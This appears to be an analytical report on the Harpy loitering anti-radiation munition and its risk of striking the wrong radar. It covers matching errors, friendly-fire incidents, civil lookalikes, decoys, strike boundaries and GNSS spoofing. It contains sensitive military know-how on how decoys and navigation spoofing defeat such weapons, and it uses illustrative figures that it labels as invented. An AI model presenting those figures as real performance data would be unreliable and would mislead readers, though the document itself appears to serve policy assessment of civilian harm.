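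None of the recognition tests in the table included a type of emitter that was new to the software. This is a serious gap because many classifiers can only assign a signal to a class they were trained on. Qu and colleagues warn that such software may "force" an unknown signal into the most similar known class. *A Detection Method of Novel Class for Radiation Source Individuals* describes frequent wrong labels and missed detections when new emitters appear. According to *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026), real environments contain too many kinds of signal to assume that the software has been trained on them all.

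Software can learn to reject unfamiliar signals. In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), a network that recognised 25 types of drone by their radio signals was right in 95.12% of cases when it had been trained on every type in the test, and in 96.08% when the test included types it had not been trained on. The network was tested on drone signals rather than radar pulses, so the figures show only that rejection is feasible.

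In this respect a simple table of ranges has an advantage over a classifier that must always choose a known class, because a signal outside every range produces no match. The seeker can mistake an unknown emitter for a target only if the emitter's signal falls inside a range, which again depends on the tolerance.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the Harpy. The original weapon is much older than these neural networks, and SIPRI's 2017 survey still described machine learning in weapons as experimental. IAI may have updated the software since then, and it may have access to secret recordings far better than anything in the open literature. The experiments show which conditions make recognition difficult, but the error rate of a particular seeker can't be worked out from them.

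### How far to trust a match

Even if commanders knew the seeker's error rate, they could not tell from it alone how many matches are right, because that also depends on how many hostile and non-hostile emitters are in the search area. A worked example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose an area contains 100 emitters, of which 5 are hostile. During a mission, the seeker matches 95% of the hostile emitters and 2% of the others. On average, it produces 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 matches on hostile emitters and 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 on others, so 4.75/(4.75 + 1.9), or about 71%, of its matches are right. If only 2 of the 100 emitters are hostile, the same seeker produces an average of 1.9 right matches and 1.96 wrong ones, and the share that are right falls to about 49%.

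If an area contains H hostile emitters and N others, and the seeker matches a fraction p of the hostile ones and a fraction q of the others, the share of its matches that are hostile is pH/(pH + qN). The next table applies this formula to four invented areas, all with p = 95% and q = 2%.

| Invented area | Hostile emitters | Other emitters | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
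| Several air-defence radars among other traffic | 5 | 95 | 4.75 | 1.90 | 71% |
| Fewer air-defence radars | 2 | 98 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 49% |
| The enemy has left | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Little other traffic | 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.10 | 98% |

The seeker is identical in all four rows, so it could perform equally well each time in a range test. Whether its matches can be trusted depends on which area the planner chose and whether the enemy is still there.

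A stricter tolerance helps most where hostile emitters are rare. Suppose that narrower ranges reduce the matches to 80% of hostile emitters and 0.5% of others. If 5 in 100 emitters are hostile, the share of matches that are correct rises from 71% to 89%. If 2 in 100 are hostile, it rises from 49% to 77%. But the seeker also misses one hostile radar in five instead of one in twenty, and aircraft flying in behind the Harpys have to face the radars it missed.

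The example probably understates the seeker's errors because it keeps the 2% fixed, although a crowded area also makes signals harder to sort and so may produce more false matches. SIPRI found that automatic target recognition in general, not only by radio signals, deteriorates rapidly as surroundings become more cluttered.

It also counts every match in a mission equally, whereas a Harpy may dive on the first one. Suppose that the crews of the 5 hostile radars in the first area hide by transmitting only a tenth of the time, while the other emitters transmit continuously. When the seeker switched on, it would find an average of 0.475 hostile matches and 1.9 wrong ones, so only 20% of the matches would be right. Waiting longer would help only if something made the weapon pass over a wrong match, such as a higher priority for another type of radar.

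Launching more weapons would not average the errors out either, because an emitter that fits a library entry today will normally fit it tomorrow as well. A 2% error rate therefore does not mean that a different emitter is misidentified at random each time. If two harmless emitters in the area resemble an entry, they resemble it for all 54 Harpys in a battery. A harmless emitter may also be the same model as the enemy's radar, in which case the match is wrong even though the seeker has measured and compared everything correctly.

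### What is public about the Harpy's seeker

Little is public about the Harpy's seeker beyond its frequency coverage. Trade-press reports give 2 to 18 GHz for the original Harpy and 0.8 to 18 GHz for the Harpy NG. The figures probably come from IAI, and no independent measurement appears to be public.

The extension is useful because many long-range search radars transmit between 1 and 2 GHz, below the reach of the original seeker. But mobile-phone networks use parts of the same band, so the receiver has more signals to discard. An antenna of a given size also measures direction less precisely at longer wavelengths, and the wavelength is about 37 cm at 0.8 GHz, compared with 15 cm at 2 GHz.

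Coverage determines which signals the receiver can detect, not how accurately it recognises them. IAI's 2025 brochure advertises "wide RF [radio frequency] coverage" and "unmatched mission success in combat", but gives no figure for either. The company has not published how often the seeker misses listed radars or matches other emitters by mistake, so nobody outside IAI and its customers can replace the invented 95% and 2% with real numbers.

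The brochure also says that the Harpy "identifies" enemy radars, but a match can identify only the type of radar and not its owner.

A library with only military entries would exclude many civil radars, because a weather radar and a missile-guidance radar usually transmit quite different signals. This doesn't prove that the Harpy can reliably tell civil radars from military ones. IAI doesn't claim that in its brochure, and no published test supports it.

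## Radars that match but should not be attacked

Even when a seeker matches a signal correctly, the weapon can attack something its planners would have spared, such as a friendly radar of the same model as the enemy's, a civil radar with a similar signal, an enemy radar parked beside a hospital, or a decoy transmitter. The table shows which of the three limits could prevent each error.

| Wrong target | Target class | Search area | Loiter time |
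|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral radar of a model the enemy also uses | No, unless planners give up the enemy's sets too | Yes, while the two sides' radars stay well apart | Partly, by leaving units less time to move |
| Civil radar with a similar signal | Yes, if planners list only signals with no civil counterpart | Yes for fixed sites, much less for ships | Partly, for passing ships |
| Enemy radar beside homes or a hospital | No | Only by leaving out whole built-up areas | Hardly |
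| Decoy transmitter | No | Only if planners know where the decoy is | No |

The closest documented evidence on such errors comes from anti-radiation missiles. They are an imperfect guide to the Harpy, because an aircrew usually fires them at a radar the aircraft has just detected, and the missiles then search for minutes rather than hours.

### Friendly and neutral radars

Crews can't steer antiradiation missiles after launch, according to the American doctrine publication *Multiservice Procedures for Antiradiation Missile Employment in a Joint Environment* (2002). It adds that the missiles may home on a radar other than the one they were fired at and can't tell friend from foe. It gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq and the coalition fighting it both operated the Soviet SA-6 and the American Hawk, two air-defence missile systems. A seeker with the SA-6's radar in its library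 would have matched SA-6 radars on either side.

When both sides use the same radar model, a stricter matching tolerance can't distinguish them. Planners could delete that model from the target library, but the weapon would then ignore the enemy's sets as well. Limiting the search area works only while the two sides' radars stay apart. A truck-mounted radar moving at 40 km/h covers 3 km during a HARM's flight of four and a half minutes, and could cover 160 km during a four-hour Harpy mission. Neutral countries' radars are even harder to plan around, because those countries have little reason to tell either side where their radars are.

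To prevent friendly fire, the doctrine calls for rules that forbid firing until certain conditions hold, and for up-to-date lists of friendly emitters for aircrews. It also treats the aircraft's precise receiver and its operator as essential. A HARM crew can therefore check a signal against the list just before firing, while Harpy planners can use the list only until launch.

Some missiles went astray even with an aircrew checking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) gives the Pentagon's tally for the Gulf War. American forces fired more than 1,000 HARMs, and at least four evidently changed frequency on the way to Iraqi targets and homed on American radars instead. Two hit ground sites, killing one Marine and wounding three, and two exploded near American warships without hurting anyone.

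That is roughly 0.4% of the missiles, but the figure covers only errors that harmed or endangered American forces and that investigators traced to a HARM. It would not include a missile that hit an Iraqi weather radar.

The rate also does not carry over to a weapon that loiters, even if its seeker is equally accurate, because a longer flight gives friendly radars more time to start transmitting. If a friendly radar of a listed type starts transmitting in the area at random times, on average once every ten hours (an invented figure), the chance that this happens during a four-and-a-half-minute flight is about 0.75%. The chance rises to 18% over two hours of loitering and 45% over six.

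The problem predates the HARM. In April 1972, during the Vietnam War, two American Shrikes, an earlier anti-radiation missile, hit the US Navy ship Worden in the Gulf of Tonkin and killed a sailor. Short accounts of the incident do not make clear whether the aircrew had mistaken the ship's radar for a North Vietnamese one or the missiles had switched to it from another target.

A missile can also home on a friendly radar of a type the enemy doesn't own. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired a HARM at an American Patriot air-defence battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, US Central Command said the battery's radar had locked on to the jet and everyone involved had acted according to their training. Iraq had no Patriots, so correctly identifying the signal would have ruled out the target.

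According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16...*, the Air Force insisted that the pilot hadn't known the radar was a Patriot. Pilots had reason to be nervous, because a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew members. Another F-16 pilot said afterwards that Patriots had been regularly locking on to aircraft and that there was now one fewer radar to do it.

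The missile disabled the radar but hurt nobody. A defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said this was because the radar stood some distance from the main battery. StrategyPage (2003) gives a second, compatible explanation without naming a source. It reports that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic.

Central Command promised to review procedures. After a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot, commanders barred Patriot crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted identification signal. These measures made Patriots less dangerous to aircraft, which gave pilots less reason to fire at them, but did not make the HARM any better at recognising a friendly radar.

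The doctrine had called for timely data on friendly emitters eight months before the strike. In practice, Patriot units in different places didn't tell each other about the anomalies they were seeing, according to *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a US Army information paper. The paper acknowledges that training and interoperability problems may have contributed to friendly fire, but it doesn't discuss the F-16 strike, so it doesn't establish what went wrong there.

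The Harpy has an advantage here because its planners are not under threat when they choose which radars it will attack, so they can leave out any they are unsure about. The F-16 pilot had little time to work out whether the radar tracking him was about to guide a missile at his aircraft. A Harpy without the Patriot on its target list would have ignored the radar near Najaf, provided that its measurements were good enough to tell a Patriot from the radars on the list.

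### Radars that do the same job

A broad library entry can match radars that nobody intended to attack. On 19 January 1991 an explosion tore about six feet off the tail of an American B-52 bomber on a night raid in Iraq. The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel's Anti-Radiation Missile...* attributes the damage to a HARM. In its account, the crew of an F-4G Wild Weasel, an aircraft that hunts air-defence radars, detected an anti-aircraft gun radar in the bombers' path and fired without identifying the exact type. American threat libraries put many gun radars in one general class because their signals are so similar. The B-52's tail radar, which aimed its own guns at pursuing fighters, fell into the same class, and the missile homed on it.

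The War Zone says this part of the story is murky. In other versions, the missile followed the bomber's missile-warning radar, or the F-4G crew mistook the bomber for the enemy from the start. Van Geffen (2021), in *Joint Task Force Proven Force and the Gulf War (Part 1)*, writes that a surface-to-air missile "apparently" caused the damage. *Why the B-52 Bomber no longer activates its tail guns*, a popular account from We Are The Mighty, says inspectors could conclude only that fire from the ground was highly unlikely. The Pentagon's tally of stray HARMs doesn't include the bomber. But the Air Force returned it to service with the nickname "In HARM's Way" painted on its nose, so the people who worked with it evidently blamed a HARM. A HARM seems the more likely cause, though nobody has established it publicly.

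The crew got home safely. Afterwards, according to van Geffen, B-52s switched from low-level to high-altitude missions. By 1992 the Air Force had also removed their tail guns. The War Zone attributes the removal to cost and changing tactics, while We Are The Mighty attributes it partly to the risk of friendly fire. Neither change would have narrowed the general class of gun radars.

If The War Zone is right, the radars' similar purpose helps to explain the resemblance. A tail-gun radar and an anti-aircraft gun radar both track aircraft at short range to aim guns, so their designers are likely to choose similar signals. The same reasoning helps to predict which civil radars are most at risk.

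A simple pulse radar has to wait for the echo of one pulse before it sends the next, or it can't match each echo to its pulse. For a maximum range R, the wait is 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. A radar with a range of 400 km must wait about 2.7 milliseconds, so it can send at most 375 pulses a second, while one with a range of 50 km can send up to 3,000. Long-range air-traffic radars and military early-warning radars are both limited to low pulse rates by their range, and both sweep the whole horizon, so they may well transmit at similar rates. Many fire-control radars, which track one aircraft precisely enough to guide a missile or aim a gun, use much higher pulse rates or a continuous signal, and civil aviation has little use for either.

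Civil and military radars also overlap in frequency. Long-range civil radars that track airliners between airports commonly use 1.2 to 1.4 GHz, and airport radars use 2.7 to 2.9 GHz. Ships' navigation radars transmit near 3 and 9.4 GHz, and weather radars use several bands in between. The original Harpy's reported coverage includes all of these except the long-range air-traffic radars, and the Harpy NG's includes those as well. Being within coverage doesn't make a radar a target, but the extended coverage that lets the Harpy NG find more military search radars also lets it detect the civil radars most like them.

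Of the civil radars, those on ships are the hardest to exclude. Many warships carry the same commercial navigation radars as merchant vessels, and a small patrol boat may have no other radar. A target entry that matches such a boat's navigation radar would also match fishing boats and tankers. Planners can find most airports and weather stations on a map and draw the search area to leave them out. This helps little with ships, because a ship doing 15 knots can travel about 55 km in two hours and enter an area that was empty at launch.

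The most effective protection against attacking the wrong radar is to put only fire-control radars on the munition's target list, but the munition will then ignore the early-warning radars that missile crews use to know where to look. IAI hasn't published which radar types its customers load, or whether it advises them to leave any out.

### A real enemy radar with civilians nearby

The seeker can correctly match an enemy radar that its crew has parked beside an apartment block. No change to the target class could protect the people inside, because the seeker measures nothing about the building.

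Planners can leave a town out of the search area, but enemy crews may notice and move their radars there, where they can transmit without fear of the Harpy. The attacker must then either tolerate this or extend the area. The problem is worse when customers launch without knowing the target's location, as IAI promises they can, because nobody can have assessed what is next to the radar. Planners can at best judge the area as a whole and consider what a typical radar site there would be near.

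A shorter loiter time gives the radar's crew fewer chances to move it, but the radar may already be beside a hospital when the weapon arrives. Staff can check a map or a recent photograph before firing a missile at a radar whose position is known. They can't do this for a radar that a loitering munition finds after launch, and a pilot who fires in self-defence usually can't either.

The Harpy's smaller warhead reduces the danger. The War Zone gives the HARM's warhead as 146 pounds (66 kg), compared with 32 kg for the original Harpy and 15 kg for the Harpy NG. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight. If explosive makes up the same share of each warhead, the original Harpy's blast reaches about 78% as far as the HARM's ((32/66)^(1/3) ≈ 0.78), and the Harpy NG's about 61% as far. Either blast would still endanger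 someone on the other side of a thin wall, and fragments can fly much farther.

### Decoys and radars that go silent

A decoy transmitter copies a radar's signal to draw fire away from the radar. The target class consists of signals, so a good copy belongs to it as much as the original. Narrowing the library entry only forces the enemy to make a better copy, and waiting longer gives the decoy more time to attract weapons. Priorities may not help, because the enemy will copy the radar that attackers most want to destroy.

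Losing a Harpy to a cheap decoy transmitter wastes money. Decoys also endanger civilians, because whoever places one chooses where in the search area the warhead lands. A decoy on the roof of a school would produce a correct match. If the enemy replaces the decoy after a hit, the new one can draw in the next Harpy too.

The enemy can also run a decoy beside the real radar. From far away, a seeker can't separate two transmitters that are close together, and it may steer toward a point between them. Suppose the two are 100 m apart and the seeker can separate sources 10 degrees apart, a figure invented for this example. The seeker can tell them apart only within about 570 m. At 185 km/h, a Harpy would have 11 seconds left to steer toward one of them, while a missile at 1,200 km/h would have less than two. The slower weapon is therefore harder to draw into the empty ground between them, though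 it may still steer toward the decoy.

A decoy can also defeat the Harpy's abort rule. If the crew switches off its radar during the dive but a nearby decoy keeps sending the same signal, the seeker may never detect a loss of signal, and the weapon will keep diving.

Attackers also use decoys, to get real radars to transmit. On the first night of the 1991 air campaign, according to van Geffen, American forces launched target drones toward Baghdad to confuse radar crews with false aircraft and help the F-4Gs find their targets. A crew that transmits to track a drone exposes its radar to any weapon that homes on the signal. The same tactic could lead a cautious crew to transmit while a Harpy is circling overhead.

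A radar that switches off leaves the target class, but a missile already in flight can stray. On 28 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, a Yugoslav radar locked on to a NATO aircraft, whose crew fired a HARM in self-defence. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, NATO said that the missile strayed into neighbouring Bulgaria after the radar went off the air. It wrecked an empty house in a suburb of Sofia, about 40 miles from the border, and nobody was hurt.

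NATO apologised and said its commanders would consider how to make such accidents less likely. Bulgaria's leaders asked for better radar equipment and offered to mark the border with lights for allied pilots. Neither measure would have guided the missile after it lost the signal.

The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* reports speculation by analysts familiar with the HARM that Yugoslav forces deliberately provoked the shot near the border and then switched off their radar. NATO was still investigating at the time, and the speculation remains unconfirmed. Whatever the crew intended, turning off the signal saved the radar, and the missile flew on with a 66 kg warhead and no signal to follow.

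Other missiles landed in Bulgaria besides the one that reached the house. In June 1999 a British minister, Baroness Symons, told the House of Lords that six missiles had fallen on Bulgarian territory since the conflict began, injuring no one (Hansard, 1999). She said NATO had admitted that five came from its own aircraft, and that the sixth was probably Yugoslav. She didn't give the types of missile, so the five from NATO aircraft may not all have been anti-radiation missiles.

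If the Harpy's abort function works as IAI advertises, an accident like the one in Sofia is less likely. But after an abort the weapon stays in the air, still armed, and the next matching signal it detects may also come from a radar that should not be attacked.

### The case for radars as a clean target class

Some analysts consider air-defence radars one of the safest targets to leave to an autonomous weapon. Federico Borsari, writing for the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, predicts that militaries will mostly confine autonomous attacks to missions where reliable data are plentiful, "the distinction between military and civilian targets is simpler", and the risk to bystanders is limited. He lists the suppression of air defences first among these missions. He considers the Harpy predictable because it attacks only within an area and radio-frequency range that a person has selected, but says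 it could still cause collateral damage.

Fire-control radars are easier to identify as military targets than soldiers are. A weapon that looked for soldiers by camera would have to tell a rifle from a farm tool, and a fighter from a man who had already dropped his weapon. Fire-control radars have almost no civilian lookalikes, and their purpose is military whoever is standing next to them. Darkness and camouflage nets don't change their signals much, and a farmer can't accidentally transmit a signal like a missile battery's.

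The incidents partly support Borsari's argument about civilians. The missiles in the Gulf War tally, the Patriot strike and the attack on USS Worden hit or endangered military radar sites and warships. The B-52, if a HARM did hit it, was also a military target. Only the missile that fell near Sofia hit a civilian building, and it had already lost its signal. None of these accounts describes a seeker mistaking a civil radar for a military one. The repeated failure was in distinguishing friend from enemy, which Borsari's argument does not cover.

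This record is weaker support than it looks, though. Armed forces have strong reasons to investigate attacks on their own troops and much less opportunity to learn what their missiles hit behind enemy lines. Aircrews had also chosen most of the original targets, so the missiles started near a radar that somebody wanted to hit, while a Harpy may start with only a region and a list of signals.

Borsari's point about predictability also needs qualifying. He writes that anti-radiation missiles attack only predefined sets of targets and can't depart from their programmed sequence. The HARMs that turned toward American radars in 1991 may have followed their programming exactly. Someone who knew the program could have predicted that they would follow a suitable signal, but would have needed to know every transmitter nearby to predict where they would land. When a weapon loiters for hours, nobody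 knows all the transmitters at launch, because some haven't been switched on yet.

A well-chosen library of target signals will exclude nearly all civilian transmitters if it is kept narrow. Early-warning radars and ships' navigation radars have the closest civil counterparts, but planners may be tempted to add them because they are useful to the enemy. If planners list only enemy fire-control radars of types that no friendly or neutral force operates, they get most of the safety that Borsari describes, though they still can't tell from the signal whether civilians live near the radar.

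## How the area and time limits work

Planners can spare an airport or a friendly radar by leaving it out of the search area, but this works only if the weapon strikes nothing outside that area. It is uncertain whether the Harpy has this limit. "Area" can mean the ground the weapon flies over, the ground on which its seeker can detect a radar, or the ground on which it may strike. These can differ in size by a factor of nine or more.

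### Where the weapon flies and what it can detect

According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, planners define the Harpy's patrol area with waypoints, which are map positions stored in its navigation computer. The weapon then attacks any hostile radar that starts transmitting "in its vicinity", a distance the article doesn't specify. The waypoints fix only the weapon's path, and its seeker picks up signals from well to either side of that path.

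Suppose, using invented figures, a weapon circles within 10 km of a chosen point and its seeker can detect a certain radar from 20 km away. The weapon flies over π × 10² ≈ 314 km². From the edge of that area, the seeker can detect the radar another 20 km out, so it covers a 30 km radius, or π × 30² ≈ 2,830 km². If nothing else restricts the weapon's strikes, a planner who checks only the inner circle for hospitals and friendly units has checked a ninth of the ground at risk.

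IAI doesn't publish the seeker's range, which varies with the radar's power and the terrain. If a radar is four times as powerful, the seeker can detect it from twice as far away. Hills shorten the range, but the curve of the Earth rarely does. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*, a report on the Harpy NG's launch in 2016, gives the weapon's altitude as 15,000 feet (about 4.6 km). From that height, the line of sight over flat ground extends about 280 km.

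The area at risk therefore differs for each entry in the emitter library. It is usually largest for powerful early-warning radars, which are also among the most similar to civil radars.

### How a weapon could respect a boundary

A weapon has to estimate where the emitter is to keep its strikes inside a set area. A passive seeker measures the direction a signal comes from but not the distance to its source. Signal strength is little help, because a weak radar nearby and a strong one far away can produce the same reading.

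The weapon can estimate its distance from a radar by measuring the radar's direction from two places and calculating where the two lines cross. If the weapon moves a distance b at right angles to the line of sight, and each direction measurement has an error of σ (in radians), the error in a distance R is roughly √2 × R²σ/b. For a radar 20 km away, a one-degree direction error and 5 km of movement give a distance error of about 2 km. At the Harpy NG's reported average speed of 120 km/h, flying those 5 km takes two and a half minutes.

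Few crews that fear an attack will transmit for that long. In ten seconds the weapon moves only 333 m, and the formula gives an error of about 30 km, more than the distance being measured. If the crew transmits again later from the same place, the computer can combine the measurements, but the calculation assumes that the radar hasn't moved.

A weapon with a steep view from above can estimate the radar's distance faster, because it needs only one measurement. Its computer calculates the distance from the weapon's height above the ground and the signal's angle below the horizon, which the seeker measures. From 4.6 km up, a radar 20 km away lies about 13 degrees below the horizon. A one-degree error in that angle would put the estimate between 18.5 and 21.7 km. The computer also needs a map of ground heights, since a radar on a hill would otherwise appear farther away than it is.

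The weapon could also fly to the radar. Defense Update describes the Harpy's attack as a near-vertical dive, so the weapon must be almost overhead when the dive begins. At 80 degrees, a dive from 4.6 km covers only about 800 m along the ground. A rule against starting a dive outside the boundary would therefore confine strikes fairly well, and the weapon would need only its own position to follow it. IAI has published nothing that shows the Harpy has this rule.

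### American missiles with strike boundaries

Several American anti-radiation missiles have a strike boundary. The standard HARM homes in on a signal wherever it comes from, and AIN's *Raytheon HDAM takes HARM new heights* (2008) reports that it will pursue radars over a wide area. An upgrade called HDAM added satellite and inertial navigation so planners could confine the missile's attacks to one zone and forbid them in others.

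According to AFCEA's *Smart Missile Ready for Action*, an HDAM can store up to four sets of geographic limits, each with as many as 25 exclusion zones. Most of the article's account comes from Jeff Wadsworth, who ran the programme at the manufacturer, Raytheon. The article gives the example of a missile that attacks targets on one side of a road and avoids a hospital on the other. The warhead still scatters fragments, so a line along the road would not be enough to protect the hospital.

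Two tests support the basic claim. *HARM Upgrade Live Fire Success*, from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation procurement command, describes a test in which a missile with a related upgrade had to identify a target outside its permitted zone and switch to one inside. The missile passed close enough to the second target to destroy it and landed within the zone. Military Embedded Systems' *U.S. Air Force completes flight test of Raytheon's upgraded HARM* reports that in 2014 an F-16 fired another upgraded HARM at an emitter while a similar emitter transmitted inside an exclusion zone, and the missile hit the correct one. The Air Force still needed more tests before it could deploy this upgrade, and the reports on both tests came from organisations with an interest in the missiles.

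AARGM, a later missile derived from the HARM, comes closest to what a Harpy would need. Miller (2008), in *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*, lists "passive ranging", or estimating an emitter's distance from its signal alone, and says that the missile rejects targets inside avoidance zones. Northrop Grumman's *AARGM Datasheet* adds that a database of ground heights supports the zone control. Miller worked for Alliant Techsystems, which made the missile at the time. His briefing lists eight successful launches, two of which involved geographic limits. In one of the two, the seeker found its target only after launch, as a Harpy's does.

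Planners load these limits before take-off, according to slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association. Miller also proposed a two-way link that would let troops on the ground add an avoidance zone while the missile was in flight. Even without that link, AARGM's boundary has to stay correct for only minutes.

### Does the Harpy have a strike boundary?

No public description of the Harpy shows that it estimates an emitter's position or rejects targets outside a boundary. IAI mentions neither function in its October 2025 brochure. On its product page, IAI promises a "safe corridor" through enemy airspace, but it doesn't say that attacks stay inside the corridor.

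The best evidence for a boundary is one phrase in Defense Update, which wrote in 2016 that the Harpy NG engages emitters "in an area of responsibility assigned to it". According to AFCEA, American missile planners use "area of responsibility" to mean a limit on where a missile may land. Defense Update may have meant such a limit, or only the region the weapon patrols.

IAI could probably add a boundary. The Harpy already has to navigate, and the American missiles combined the same kinds of sensor before 2010. Customers may well have asked for a boundary, and IAI may have left it out of its advertising. But the selling point of these weapons is that nobody has to supply a position. IAI's Boaz Levy told Janes (2019) that the Mini Harpy attacks without "relying on a precise reference point".

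TWZ's *Kamikaze drones that hunt electronic warfare systems wanted by SOCOM* reports that US Special Operations Command has asked for a loitering drone that can attack emitters autonomously. The command suggests that the drone's seeker could use an emitter's location as well as its type of signal. This is a request to industry, not a description of a working weapon.

Without evidence of a boundary, a cautious planner should assume the munition could attack anything its seeker can detect. In the hypothetical example, this means checking 2,830 km² rather than 314 km².

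### What jamming and spoofing do to a search area

All these limits depend on the weapon's estimate of its own position. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates that position by comparing how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. Jamming prevents this by overwhelming the receiver with a strong signal in the same frequency range, as the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) explains. Spoofing imitates the satellites' signals, so the receiver calculates a false position.

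Guided weapons often carry inertial navigation as well. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure each turn and change of speed, and a computer adds these up to track the weapon's position since launch. An enemy can't jam this with radio signals, but small errors accumulate. Inertial units on airliners typically drift by about a nautical mile (1.85 km) an hour, and an expendable weapon may carry a cheaper unit that drifts faster. Even at the airliner's rate, a weapon forced by jamming to rely on inertial navigation alone for nine hours could end up about 17 km from its computed position. An error of 20 km would move a circle with a radius of 10 km completely off the area the planner chose.

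Spoofing can be worse because the computer may not detect that anything is wrong. Suppose false signals place the weapon 50 km east of its true position. The weapon steers west until its calculated position agrees with the plan, then patrols a circle 50 km west of the right one. Any strike boundary shifts the same way, so an exclusion zone meant for an airport would instead cover land 50 km to the west. Software can compare the satellite position with the inertial one and reject a sudden jump, but an enemy who shifts the false position slowly may escape the check.

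Neither kind of interference disrupts the final dive, because the seeker follows the radar's signal. A weapon that is off course can therefore still hit a radar accurately, and that radar may be in a country the weapon was not meant to attack.

IAI claims "immunity to GNSS jamming" for the Harop (GNSS means satellite navigation), but it doesn't explain the claim or mention spoofing. Its Harpy brochure from the same month doesn't include this claim, so the only such claim for the Harpy is Palladyne AI's, which is also unexplained. IAI also hasn't said what the Harpy does when it can no longer determine its position. It could destroy itself, return to inertial navigation or search wherever it is, and the area limit would mean something different in each case.

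### Drones that crossed borders in 2026

Nobody has published a case of a spoofed Harpy, but Ukraine's long-range drones show how far interference may push an aircraft off course. In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, and some of its drones came down in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) describes three crashes in March. On 23 March, a drone crashed in Lithuania's Varėna district during an attack on the Russian port of Primorsk. On 25 March, one crashed in Latvia's Krāslava municipality and another hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere in Estonia. The three analysts, from a Polish government-funded think tank, consider Russian electronic warfare the likely cause. According to the Lithuanian authorities, the first drone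 had flown over Belarus (UNDEF, *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos, ¿Rusia los redirigió?*).

These accounts name places but don't give a measured displacement, so the distances have to come from a map. Varėna is about 700 km from Primorsk, but that overstates the error, because the drone may have gone astray on the way north. A straight line from Chernihiv in northern Ukraine to Primorsk passes nearly 400 km east of Varėna. That distance may be a better guide, though the launch site and planned route aren't public. Auvere lies within about 20 km of the Russian border, so a drone flying up the Russian side would have needed only a small error to reach it.

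More crossings followed. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that Finnish border guards found a drone on the ice of Lake Pyhäjärvi on 1 April. On 7 May two drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one hit an empty oil tank in Rēzekne, roughly 40 km from the border. Also in May, a NATO F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia, according to DW (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Russia is redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace* (2026) reports that a French jet shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. According to Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026), the incidents brought down Latvia's government.

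Most of those who blame Russian interference are Ukrainian or Baltic officials, who have reasons to do so. The Lithuanian and Ukrainian foreign ministers go further and say that Russia diverted drones on purpose. That is harder to establish than jamming, since a drone that loses its position can drift over a border by itself. A Latvian officer quoted by UNDEF said only that one drone had either veered off course or met electromagnetic interference. Mechanical failure could explain some cases. Poland and Romania also had drone incursions in 2025, but an incursion alone doesn't prove that somebody interfered with the drone's navigation.

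The crashes also don't show how often interference succeeds. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, points out that Ukraine launched hundreds of drones toward north-western Russia and that relatively few strayed into neighbouring countries. That count omits drones that went astray and crashed inside Russia. 1News' *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) reports that some of the drones that crossed the border went undetected until they hit the ground. Others may therefore have fallen in forests or lakes without anyone noticing.

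A drone bound for an oil terminal hits whatever lies beneath it when its flight ends, but a Harpy that reached the wrong country would switch on its seeker and search for radars. If no radar there matched its library, the Harpy would probably do less harm than the drone that hit the oil tank. If the country used the same types of radar as the enemy, the Harpy could attack one of them. A country that detects an intruder also has good reason to switch on more radars, which would give the Harpy more signals to compare with its library.

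### How a mission ends

The weapon's fuel limits how long a mission can last. According to Ynetnews, the Harpy NG can stay in the air for about nine hours, 40% longer than its predecessor, which implies about six and a half hours for the older weapon. Defense Update's figure of six hours for the Harpy NG covers only loiter time. That fits a nine-hour flight if the flight out takes three hours, which at 120 km/h would cover 360 km.

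Planners can presumably end a mission before the fuel runs out. Defense Update says that Harpys can support either continuous operations or "time limited strike packages", meaning groups of aircraft that need protection only during a raid, but it doesn't describe the setting that would end a mission early. A software deadline works only if the weapon's computer and disposal mechanism work. If either fails, the fuel still runs out, but a weapon that flies until its tank is empty comes down wherever it happens to be.

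Defense Update reports that the original Harpy destroys itself over a designated area if it detects no radar during its mission. If its primary target isn't there, the Harpy NG can attack a secondary target or crash in a predetermined area, according to Ynetnews. Watts and Bode's catalogue lists the same two options but cites Ynetnews, so it isn't independent confirmation. IAI's current brochure mentions neither option.

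A munition that explodes in the air scatters fragments over the disposal area, while one that crashes could leave a warhead with 15 kg of explosive on the ground. IAI hasn't published how often the self-destruct mechanism fails, or whether it makes the warhead safe before a crash.

Flying to a disposal area also takes time. If the nearest empty ground or stretch of sea is 50 km from the patrol area, a weapon flying at 120 km/h has to leave 25 minutes before its fuel runs out. It isn't public whether the seeker stays active on this last flight. If it does, the weapon keeps searching after the planned search has ended, over ground that planners may not have checked for that purpose. Spoofing the weapon's navigation would also shift the location of its disposal area.

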